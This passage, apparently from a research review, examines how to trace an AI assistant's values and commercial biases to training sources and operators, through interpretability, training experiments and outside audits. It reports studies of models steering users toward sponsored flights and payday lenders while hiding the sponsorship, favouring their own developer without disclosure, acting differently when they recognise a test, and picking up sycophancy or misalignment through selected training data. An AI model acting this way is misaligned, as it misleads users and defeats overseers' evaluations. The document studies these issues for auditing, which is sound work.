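The answer also depends on which components the researcher treats as mediators. Vig and colleagues found that gender bias in GPT-2 was concentrated in the middle layers when they studied attention heads, but strongest at the very beginning of the network when they studied neurons. If the mediator is every neuron at once, the indirect effect equals the total effect by definition, and the direct effect is zero. Saying that 80% of a sponsor's influence passes through some part of a model therefore means little without a reason for choosing that part. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the options, recommends looking for new kinds of mediator that people can interpret without too much computation. Dobriban thinks fully rigorous methods for intervening on such mediators do not yet exist.

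### Whose position it is

Even a perfect map of these routes would not settle what "the model's own position" refers to. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe on the choices that Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, made between pairs of tasks. When they used the probe's direction to steer the model towards one task and away from the other, it chose the first about 99% of the time, and when they reversed the steering, about 1% of the time. With no special instructions, the probe rated harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones. When the prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe rated harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. The same direction therefore tracked opposite preferences depending on which character the model was playing.

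An operator can choose the character a model plays in the system prompt. Pradhan and colleagues told every model only that it was a helpful assistant, so the positions they recorded belong to that persona. If a booking site told its assistant to be a connoisseur of comfortable travel, the assistant might take a different position on cheap flights, and a probe would then measure the operator's preference.

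Patching can trace an operator's preference of this kind because the operator expresses it in the prompt, which the researcher can change. It can't trace preferences that entered during training, because both runs of a patching experiment use the same weights and so contain the same contributions from the people who wrote the training text, the raters and the developer. Those contributions determine how strongly the model responds to a sponsor's line, but comparing the runs can't separate one contributor's share from another's.

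Steering has the same limit. The relation it tests is the last arrow in

training → position → advice

and reversing Qwen's advice reveals nothing about the first arrow. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training determines how far each model's position influences its advice, since all six were able to argue either side. This is a reasonable inference, and it rules out a mere lack of ability. But the six developers used different text, different raters and different guidelines. Grok's firm opposition to cancelling student debt could have come from newspaper columns, from raters who liked decisive answers or from a rule that its developer wrote, and finding out which would require varying the training itself.

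## Tracing values back to pretraining text and human raters

An experiment on training changes one ingredient, such as the base model or the raters' verdicts, trains a new model, and compares it with the old one. The base model, which has learned only from the large collection of text, is the starting point for everything that follows. It can also affect the final model indirectly, because developers usually make the reward model by taking a language model and adding a layer that outputs a score. The routes are

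base model → final model

base model → reward model → final model

raters' verdicts → reward model → final model

### Splitting the base model's effect

In the last of these steps, training rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the model that balances these aims best:

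trained(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Here base(y) is the probability that the base model gives to answer y, r(y) is the reward model's score, and β sets how much the reward counts against staying close to the base. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The missing constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers, A and B. Dividing one formula by the other and taking logarithms gives

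ln[trained(A)/trained(B)] = ln[base(A)/base(B)] + β × [r(A) − r(B)]

The left side is the log-odds of A against B. The base model contributes one term and the reward model the other.

Suppose a user asks which flight to take. Answer A recommends the cheapest and answer B the most comfortable. The base model's odds of giving A rather than B are 4 to 1, the reward model scores B one point higher, and β is 2. The log-odds of A are then ln 4 − 2 = −0.61, so the odds are 0.54 to 1 and the probability of A is 0.54/1.54 = 0.35. The reward model has reversed the base model's preference. With β at 0.5, the probability of A would be 0.71, and A would still be the more likely answer. The developer chooses β, so it can determine which answer is more likely even if it has no view about flights.

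Now suppose the developer switches to a second base model, which has no preference between the answers. A reward model made from it, using the same verdicts, scores B 1.3 points higher instead of 1. Combining each base model with each reward model gives these probabilities of A:

| | Reward model made from the first base | Reward model made from the second base |
|---|---|---|
| First base model | 0.35 | 0.23 |
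| Second base model | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Switching both models lowers the log-odds by 1.99, of which 1.39 comes directly from the base model and 2 × 0.3 = 0.60 comes through the reward model. The reward model's share is 30% whichever change comes first. In probabilities, the total effect is 0.28, and the reward model's share is 18% if the base model changes first or 43% if the reward model does. The booking site example has the same ambiguity, which disappears in log-odds only because the effects add up on that scale. The mixed cells need no cross-world assumption, because a developer can train either base model with either reward model.

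Real training only approximates the formula. It stops after a limited number of steps, uses a sample of answers and usually includes other stages, so the measured log-odds may not divide exactly as they do in the formula.

The influence that reaches the model through raters may also originate with someone else. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply evidence and raters who speak for a population. If a company tests its raters against its own reference answers, the raters are standing in for the designers, and an experiment that changes their verdicts may mostly measure the company's influence.

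### Llama, Gemma and the greatest thing ever

Christian and colleagues looked for the base model's influence in ten leading reward models, six made from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models. They used 54 questions, half like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. The reward models scored possible one-word answers from a dictionary that psychologists compiled. Some words concern agency, the pursuit of one's own goals ("freedom", "success"), and others concern communion, or relationships with other people ("love", "family").

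For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. Among the ten highest-scoring words in the whole vocabulary, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favored communion, but less strongly.

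This comparison alone can't establish the cause, because the ten models also differed in training data and size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. They used one dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another.

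With the 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. Runs with more data had a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, and it still differed from both at the largest sample. Some reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

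These experiments are good evidence for the arrow from base model to reward model, but Christian and colleagues did not go on to train language models with the new reward models. The formula implies that the difference would carry over to a finished assistant, but the size of that indirect effect remains unmeasured. The researchers also appear to have trained only one reward model for each combination of base model and dataset, so some of the variation between runs could be chance.

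### What comes with a base model

Llama and Gemma differ in their training text, their architecture, how they divide words into tokens, and many decisions by their developers. Comparing them therefore can't establish that the people who wrote Llama's training text cared more about freedom and the people who wrote Gemma's cared more about love. The models that Christian and colleagues started from had also already received further training from Meta and Google, which could have brought in other raters' preferences.

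They also checked the versions from before that further training and found the same pattern in the probabilities those models gave to agency and communion words. That makes pretraining a likely source. They then compared every available pairing of the further-trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, except those with the largest Llama. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama and "Love" of Gemma. This consistency makes a fluke in one model unlikely, but each pairing still changes everything that differs between the two model families at once.

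Even an experiment that changed only the text would not isolate the writers' influence, because the developer chooses whose text to include. Frauen and colleagues point out that filters for toxic language may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. A model might then express few of a community's preferences even though members of that community had written a lot. To separate the writers' influence from the filter's, a developer would have to train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, with everything else the same. To find the influence of a particular group of writers, the developer would have to train a further model without their text.

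### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning, the further training of a base model on a smaller dataset, takes much less computation to repeat than pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two collections of instructions and answers that developers had used to fine-tune them. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which produced 12 models.

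They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. In one test, they asked a model "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" before asking it to choose a percentage, and the bias score measured how far the first question moved its answer. Each model's 32 scores should be similar to those of models with the same fine-tuning data if that data determined the biases, or to those of models with the same base if pretraining did.

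The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. A silhouette score measures how much closer the members of a group are to each other than to the other group, with a maximum of 1. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The researchers conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But 0.104 is still low, so a model's base reveals only a little about its whole list of biases. The experiment also favored the base model, because the researchers saved money by cutting one collection from 15 million examples to 350,000 and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. More extensive fine-tuning might have changed the biases more. However, the researchers found the same pattern in models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned in full.

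One of their results is hard to attribute to either pretraining or fine-tuning alone. On a test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgments of valid arguments, both base models scored near zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After the original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo models still scored below zero and most of the T5 models still scored above it. Pretraining seems to have determined how each model would react to fine-tuning. This is an interaction, and dividing it between the two stages would be as arbitrary as dividing the joint part of the sponsor's effect.

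Other work points to a later stage of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and found that fine-tuning on example answers generally establishes a model's values, while later training on preferences rarely changes them. It also found that different training algorithms produced different values from the same preference data. The two studies' results are compatible because cognitive biases and expressed values are different outcomes, but neither supports the general claim that values come from pretraining.

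Training a model on preference data about one value can also change its support for very different values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on one value at a time, using 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values, and measured how the training changed each model's support for 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would promote the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activations was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. A rater who rewards empathy may therefore change the model's position on something the rater never considered, and this would be hard to predict from reading the ratings.

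### Traits that pass through neutral data

In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), the training data had no visible connection with the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the design. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. After a filter removes anything that isn't a number or a separator, a "student" model trains on 10,000 of these sequences. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal much more often than it did before this training.

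The design isolates the teacher's prompt as a cause, but the effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards. When they removed the system prompt that had accompanied the training examples, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on the number of weights that LoRA added, and it vanished when they retrained all the weights. Zhao and Zhong (2026) report in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference that only resembles the teacher's.

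Raters judge text rather than write it, so Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment closer to rating. A student model wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The student saw only the scores. Kim and Choi paired each run with another in which the judge preferred a different animal. Of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's favourite. When scoring syllables, the judges had favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name.

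Kim and Choi then intervened on the mediator. They separated the scores into a part the two judges shared and a part on which they differed, and trained students on the shared part alone. The transfer disappeared, so the difference in scores had mediated it. The effects were small, and in several combinations the animal the student named hardly changed. They also detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. A human rater has even less in common with the student, so these results are weak evidence that people pass on their private tastes in the same way. More worryingly, judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers did affect the students' answers.

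A model can pick up a trait from ordinary training data even if nobody put it there deliberately. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studies how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after training on preference pairs. Many of those pairs were built by always preferring a large Qwen model's answer to a small one's. The training data contained no examples of giving in to users, but the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one.

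The formula from the flight example helps to explain this. The reward that best fits such a rule is

r(y) = ln[large(y)/small(y)]

where large(y) and small(y) are the probabilities that the two Qwen models give to answer y. Training on this reward makes the student more like the large model wherever the two differ, including on matters that nobody was rating. Blank and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels. With the large model's answers as the winners, the student gave in 35% of the time. With the small model's answers as the winners, it gave in 0.6% of the time. They also trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers, and the ratio of the teachers' rates, on a log scale, accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

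Reversing the labels convincingly identifies the effect of the rule because the texts stayed the same. But there is no reason to think that anyone wanted a model that gives in to users. The developer wanted better answers and used the large model as a guide to quality. Tracing a behaviour back through training can therefore end at a decision instead of a preference, in which case the behaviour serves nobody in particular.

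Somebody could also use the same mechanism on purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000 ordinary ones to make a student model more sycophantic or misaligned. The method gives a model a prompt describing the desired trait, then picks the pairs where the prompt most increases the model's preference for the winning answer, without changing any verdicts. If people gave those verdicts, a researcher who varied only the verdicts would attribute the effect to the raters, even though it depended on whoever chose the subset.

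### The effect of a single rating

Retraining a model without each rating in turn would show what every rating contributed, but nobody could afford it for a large dataset. Influence functions estimate the answer from one trained model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. For rating i, the estimate is

influence(i) = −∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

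The last term, ∇ℓᵢ, describes how rating i pushes on the model's weights. H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, which determines how far the push would move them. L is the reward model's error on a separate set of test verdicts, and ∇L shows how that error changes as the weights move. A positive result means that counting rating i slightly more in training would make the reward model worse at predicting the test verdicts.

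H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximated it and compressed the other quantities. For 100,000 ratings, the compression took about 11 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds.

They took 15,000 verdicts on pairs of answers and altered 6.56% of them to favour the longer answer. For the test set, they chose verdicts in which the better answer was also concise. A randomly chosen altered verdict had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time. When they altered verdicts to favour flattery instead, this happened 71% of the time. They also applied the method to the original verdicts and asked people to check the 100 that it rated most harmful. The checkers considered 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

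This is useful for finding bad ratings, but the result depends on the test set. When Min and colleagues took the test verdicts from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. An analyst who prefers long answers could choose a test set that makes raters who prefer concise ones look harmful. Analysts who report influence scores therefore have to state whose standard the test set reflects.

Adding up one rater's scores gives a rough estimate of that rater's influence, but this method can badly underestimate the influence of a group. If a thousand raters all prefer the same kind of answer, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though removing them all could change the model completely. GPT-2's backup attention heads caused the same problem for patching. The scores also describe the reward model's errors, so linking them to the assistant's behaviour requires tracing the rest of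 the causal chain.

Attribution is harder still when a model learns from its own answers. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small Qwen model to reply to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", partly by giving extra reward to some of the answers that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal then used several methods based on the same idea as influence functions to look for the answers responsible. These methods did more than four times as well as chance, but a control that ranked training steps by how much they pushed on the weights, with no reference to "QZXBT", did about as well.

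In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, Nautiyal got a clearer result by retraining the model without the specially rewarded answers. The habit's frequency fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference in any run.

### How many training runs are enough

Chance affects training as well as individual replies. Nautiyal's main experiment trained a model three times with identical settings, and the resulting models produced "QZXBT" in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. The average is 70%, but with three runs this far apart, a standard 95% confidence interval would cover the full range from 0% to 100%. If training always varied this much, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two sets of raters would take roughly 140 runs with each set.

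That many runs are realistic only for small models and short training. Kim and Choi repeated each combination 8 to 28 times, always in pairs, for a total of more than 700 runs on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They needed pairs because the changes shared by both students in a pair varied by 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect they were looking for, and comparing the two students cancels those changes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned several hundred models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters, but on only a few thousand examples each.

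Itzhak and colleagues call it costly and unrealistic to pretrain the same model on different collections of text. Frauen and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of a new mixture of text from a limited number of training runs. This could show how a model would change if it were trained on more news and fewer web forums. It would be much less reliable for estimating the effect of a small group of writers, which could easily be smaller than the prediction error.

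The four-way comparison in the flight example is feasible because it needs only two existing base models, two reward models and enough repeats. It would measure how much of a base model's effect on an assistant's values passes through the reward model. But researchers would probably run it on small models, and the result might not hold for large ones. In Christian and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between Llama's "Freedom" and Gemma's "Love" generally grew with model size.

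## Testing a deployed system from outside

Journalists, consumer groups and most regulators cannot retrain a company's assistant. They can usually only send it messages and read the replies. They can still reword a request, or change a label on material they supply, such as the name of a product's manufacturer. They can also open several accounts and give each a different history or apparent income.

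If a tester randomly chooses which version of a message to send the assistant, comparing the average outcomes gives the total effect of changing the message, free of confounding. But the tester sees only the reply, so they can't tell how the change produced that effect. Rewording a request for flights, for example, may alter the assistant's search terms, the list of flights returned and the way the model reads that list.

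Outsiders can also vary only the inputs they control. On the booking site, an outsider who asked for the cheapest flight in a random half of conversations would get the sponsor's flight at a rate of 0.62 with the request and 0.70 without it. The difference of −0.08 correctly estimates the request's effect. But the outsider couldn't estimate the sponsor's effect, which is 0.46, because the deal is in force in all of their conversations. An advertiser could estimate it by switching its own sponsorship on and off at random, much as Pal and Susarla varied the hidden metadata of their own ads on Meta.

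Researchers who have no sponsorship to switch can act as the operator themselves. Most developers sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a programmer send text straight to the model, including a system prompt. An outsider can therefore vary the line about the sponsor in that prompt. However, this tests a product the researchers built, which may differ from any that people use.

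### A sponsor's line in the system prompt

Wu and colleagues took this approach. Their system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model give priority to certain airlines, and the model had to recommend one of two flights. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight, which cost nearly twice as much, 83% of the time. The rate was 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

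These rates were measured with the sponsor's line in place, so finding the line's effect also requires the rate without it. That rate is probably low when the flights are otherwise similar, but it may not be zero, since a model might take a high price as a sign of quality.

The researchers did vary the user's apparent wealth. When details in the message suggested a well-off traveller, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for a disadvantaged one. This gap of about 15 points doesn't show whom the models were serving. They may have inferred that wealthy people mind the price less, which would serve the user, or that wealthy people are easier to sell to, which would serve the sponsor.

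In a further experiment, the prompt stated the user's funds (from $400 to $200,000) and the site's commission (1, 10 or 20%). For each model, Wu and colleagues fitted a formula with a baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, a weight on the user's cost relative to their wealth, and a weight on the commission. Most models responded to the user's cost. Their response to the commission was less consistent, although models that nearly always recommended the sponsored flight had little room to do so more often. The models generally seem to have followed the operator's request without closely tracking the profit that was the reason for it.

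Prompts can also have effects that are hard to predict from their wording. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Perhaps any mention of the conflict drew attention to the sponsorship, but the rates alone can't confirm that. Two rewordings of the original sponsorship instruction made no significant difference on average, but this is only mildly reassuring because shifts in opposite directions for different models could cancel out.

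In *Just Ask for a Table*, another team repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. An ordinary user can therefore undo most of the operator's influence with one sentence, at least in this setting. It is again unclear how the request produces this effect. Writing out the prices may make the model take them into account, or the model may present the table without recommending a flight.

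The same prompt would not help someone who doesn't know what to compare. In another test, the system prompt told the model to promote three payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models mentioned a lender or a payday loan in every one of 200 replies, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8% of 1,000 replies.

The team also found how easily a test like this can go wrong. Their first version, which they built from Wu and colleagues' written description, contained three errors that raised no alarm:

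- The judge, a second model that classified the replies, had a limit of 64 tokens. Judges that reason before answering used up the limit and returned nothing, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% instead of something like 65%.
- Some models returned their answers in an unexpected field, and the software stored a blank reply.
- The judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, which quoted the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It took this for disclosure to the user. The rate at which models concealed the sponsorship came out at 3%, when the original figure was about 96%.

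Even the corrected version disagreed with the original on GPT-4o. The new rate was 45%. The team put the old one at 71% and suggested that OpenAI had changed the model between the tests. This may be right, but the 71% is doubtful. The team calculated it by treating Wu and colleagues' baseline figures for GPT-4o, 0.77 and 1.00, as log-odds. All the published baselines lie between 0 and 1, which would be a strange coincidence if they were log-odds. Claude 4.5 Opus has a baseline of exactly 0 with reasoning switched on. As log-odds, that would mean a rate of 50%, but in that mode the model never recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users in the main experiment. If the baselines are probabilities, the old rate for GPT-4o was about 89%. The old rate also came from the version of the test that stated the commission and the user's funds, so it isn't quite comparable with the new one.

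### A drug advertisement before the question

A study by Omar and colleagues, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, included the missing comparison. The researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or immediately after a real, labelled drug advertisement (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. Because the patient and the treatment options stayed the same, the difference of nearly 13 percentage points is the total effect of adding the ad.

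The effect behind that average varied widely by developer, as Jeannot (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments*. It was over 20 points for all three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations, the drug was never chosen without the ad and always chosen with it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

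The ads mostly shifted which acceptable treatment the models recommended, and did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This limits the harm but makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor who checked any single answer against the guidelines would find nothing wrong. The models mentioned the ad in only 29.9% of free-text replies, with rates ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6.

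According to Jeannot, replies that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, while other replies repeated 19.4%. A mediation analysis could examine whether the arguments persuaded the models, but the researchers randomised the ad and not the use of its arguments. The models may therefore have chosen the drug for some other reason and then used the ad's arguments to justify the choice.

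An experimenter could separate the routes by varying the ad's contents. One version would show the brand name without the arguments, another would give the arguments without the brand name or the "advertisement" label, and a third would include everything. If the arguments alone produced the whole shift, the models would be responding to information, some of which might be worth responding to. If the brand name produced the shift without the arguments, the shift couldn't be defended as a response to useful information.

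The study placed the ad in the model's input, which real products may or may not do. In the chain

payment → ad in the model's input → recommendation

it measured the second arrow. OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT's ads are separate from its answers, so that the first arrow is missing. The 13 points are therefore no estimate of what an advertiser gets by buying an ad in ChatGPT today. They are a good reason to check that the separation holds.

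A brand can also gain from its reputation without placing an ad. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five models favoured well-known drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The preference was associated with name recognition and online visibility. This is consistent with marketing having reached the models through their training text, but the brands' fame was not randomly assigned. A brand may be visible online because doctors have long used it, and a model could have learned the preference from them. Swapping the brand names between two product descriptions would show how much the name itself affects the recommendation, but not whose influence gave the name that effect.

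### Models that favour their own developer

An assistant's developer can also gain from its answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tilt their answers towards their own values without telling the user. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. The researchers changed only the company's name, sampled many answers to each version and compared the probabilities.

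This design doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The chance of a crash doesn't depend on which company a user has in mind, so the two versions should get the same forecast on average. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected their estimate. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

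Betley and colleagues found much the same pattern when a user showed the models a tweet that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely any company was to reach artificial general intelligence with such models. They also had coding agents grade a file of written answers. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.

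It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic's wishes have reached Claude's answers. But the experiment did not vary what Anthropic wanted. In the chain

developer's wish → training → model's disposition → answer

the researchers changed the company's name in the user's message, which tests how the finished disposition responds.

The disposition could have arisen even if Anthropic did not want it. People tend to speak well of their employers, and a model trained on their writing might speak well of Anthropic once it learns that Anthropic made it. Training documents that describe Anthropic as a careful company could have the same effect, even if Anthropic wrote them for another purpose and would be embarrassed by a biased forecast. Gemini was more pessimistic about an investment in Google, which Google is unlikely to have wanted, so a tilt in a model's answers is not enough to show what its developer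 wants.

The comparison with GPT rules out the explanation that general news coverage simply made Anthropic look like the safer investment, because GPT models should have absorbed some of that coverage too. But Claude and GPT differ in many ways, and their developers' intentions are only one possible reason for the difference in bias. GPT's lack of bias also doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models to be more impartial. Betley and colleagues point out that GPT models may just give less weight to their parent company's interests. They also warn against using these tests to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and so were more likely to find Claude's biases. Many of the biases were also small.

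An outsider with API access could tell Claude in the system prompt that OpenAI made it. If Claude then favoured OpenAI instead, its belief about who made it would mediate at least part of the favouritism. To test the effect of the developer's wish, someone would need to change what the model learns about that wish in training, as Højmark and colleagues did with the preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

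Evidence of favouritism from other fields has similar gaps. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, cites one study in which models recommending AI products ranked those of their own developers about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified. That comparison treats the benchmarks as the measure of merit, so a product with strengths they miss would look like a favourite. The review also cites a study of seven code-writing models that favoured particular providers and sometimes replaced a service the user had specified, without telling the user. The review found no study that demonstrated systematic commercial steering in consumer health.

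### What can go wrong

Replies to the same message vary so much that a pair of screenshots, showing one reply to each of two messages, is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose an assistant recommends a flight 40% of the time whatever the user writes. Someone who tried each message once would see the flight after the first but not the second in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of attempts, and might well publish this as evidence that the wording mattered. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions three times each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Each system's three answers disagreed on whether to call anything "the best" for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system.

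The API is also a poor substitute for the product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the public version of ChatGPT or Gemini and then, a fraction of a second later, to the corresponding API. Of the websites displayed in either answer, an average of 12.0% appeared in both for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, so the fair comparison is with the overlap between two runs of the same product. Still, testing the API is not enough to show whether the website has a bias.

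One reason for the difference may be a system prompt that outsiders can't see. In the API tests by Wu and colleagues, the researchers wrote the prompt themselves. Someone testing a live booking site doesn't know whether the prompt contains a sponsor's line. The hidden prompt stays constant during a short experiment, so it doesn't bias the estimated effect of the user's message, but the estimate applies only under that prompt. As with the table request, a message that has a large effect under one operator's instructions may have none under another's.

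The hidden prompt also changes often. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI rewrote the prompt of one Grok feature several times within a week in July 2025. Anthropic's prompts for Claude at first permitted some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, then prohibited graphic versions within months. The model can change too, and the public ChatGPT page that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested did not show logged-out users which model they were using. A tester who tries one message in March and another in April can't separate the effect of the message from that of an update. Sending both messages during the same hours, in random order, exposes them equally to any change, but the result can still go out of date.

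Collecting more responses can't make up for having few developers to compare. Omar and colleagues analysed 258,559 responses, which is ample for measuring how an ad affects each of 12 models. But those models came from only three companies, which is too few to test whether some policy at Anthropic explains the Claude results, because the companies differ in many other ways.

Feedback between users and a system also makes testing difficult. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser profile and a logged-out session for every question they put to ChatGPT and Gemini, so that one answer could not affect the next. Their test therefore leaves out whatever a product does with a user's history. An auditor could instead assign histories at random to new accounts and measure their total effect, though on a site like the one with the altered profiles, that total would combine the ranking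 program's use of the history with the assistant's. Users and operators also react to each other. If millions of people began asking for a neutral table, operators with sponsors would have a reason to rewrite their prompts, and the 1.0% figure might no longer hold.

Many of these studies rely on AI models to read the replies, and the judges' errors can bias an effect in any direction. The simplest case is a judge that errs equally under both settings. Suppose it recognises 90% of the recommendations of the sponsor's flight and wrongly reports one in 10% of the other replies. Then

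measured rate = 0.1 + 0.8 × true rate

On the booking site, the judge's errors turn true rates of 0.16 and 0.62 into measured rates of 0.228 and 0.596, which shrinks the effect from 0.46 to 0.368 but doesn't reverse it. Errors that depend on the treatment are more dangerous, like those of the judge that mistook the words "Sponsoring Partners" in the private reasoning for disclosure. Those words appeared because of the sponsorship, so such a judge could make a sponsored assistant look more candid than an unsponsored one.

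A judge may also favour replies from particular models. The grading experiment by Betley and colleagues is a good reason to hide the name of the model that wrote each reply, especially when the judge comes from the same developer. Simple keyword counts avoid this bias but make other errors. In the payday-loan test, a reply that warned against a lender by name counted as promoting it. The team checked 30 replies and put such errors below 2%, but that sample is too small to support the figure. Even if all 30 were classified correctly, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

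A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Betley and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on recent Claude models list exceptions to the models' general honesty that involve awareness of graders and evaluations. Randomisation keeps the comparison fair as long as both versions look equally artificial, but the test then measures the effect only in conversations that look like tests. A model might well recognise a test if the prompt offers exactly two flights and favours the one at double the price. Real shopping questions, like those that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took from logs of people's conversations with chatbots, should be harder to recognise as tests. But even these would be unlikely to reveal a secret loyalty that appears only under a private activation condition, because the tester would have to meet that condition by luck.

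### What each kind of access allows

Greater access lets an investigator intervene at more points, and each point makes different effects identifiable:

| Access | What the investigator can vary | Effects that become identifiable | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the live product | Messages, labels, account histories | Total effect of each on the reply | Effect of the operator's instructions or of a deal the investigator can't switch |
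| System prompt, in a working copy | The sponsor's line | Total effect of the line, and its controlled direct effect at each list position if the investigator also supplies the list | How the deal changes the list |
| System prompt and ranking program | The line and the sponsor field, separately | Direct, indirect and joint parts of the deal's effect | Routes inside the model |
| Weights | Activations during a run | Natural direct and indirect effects through chosen components | Which contributor to training was responsible |
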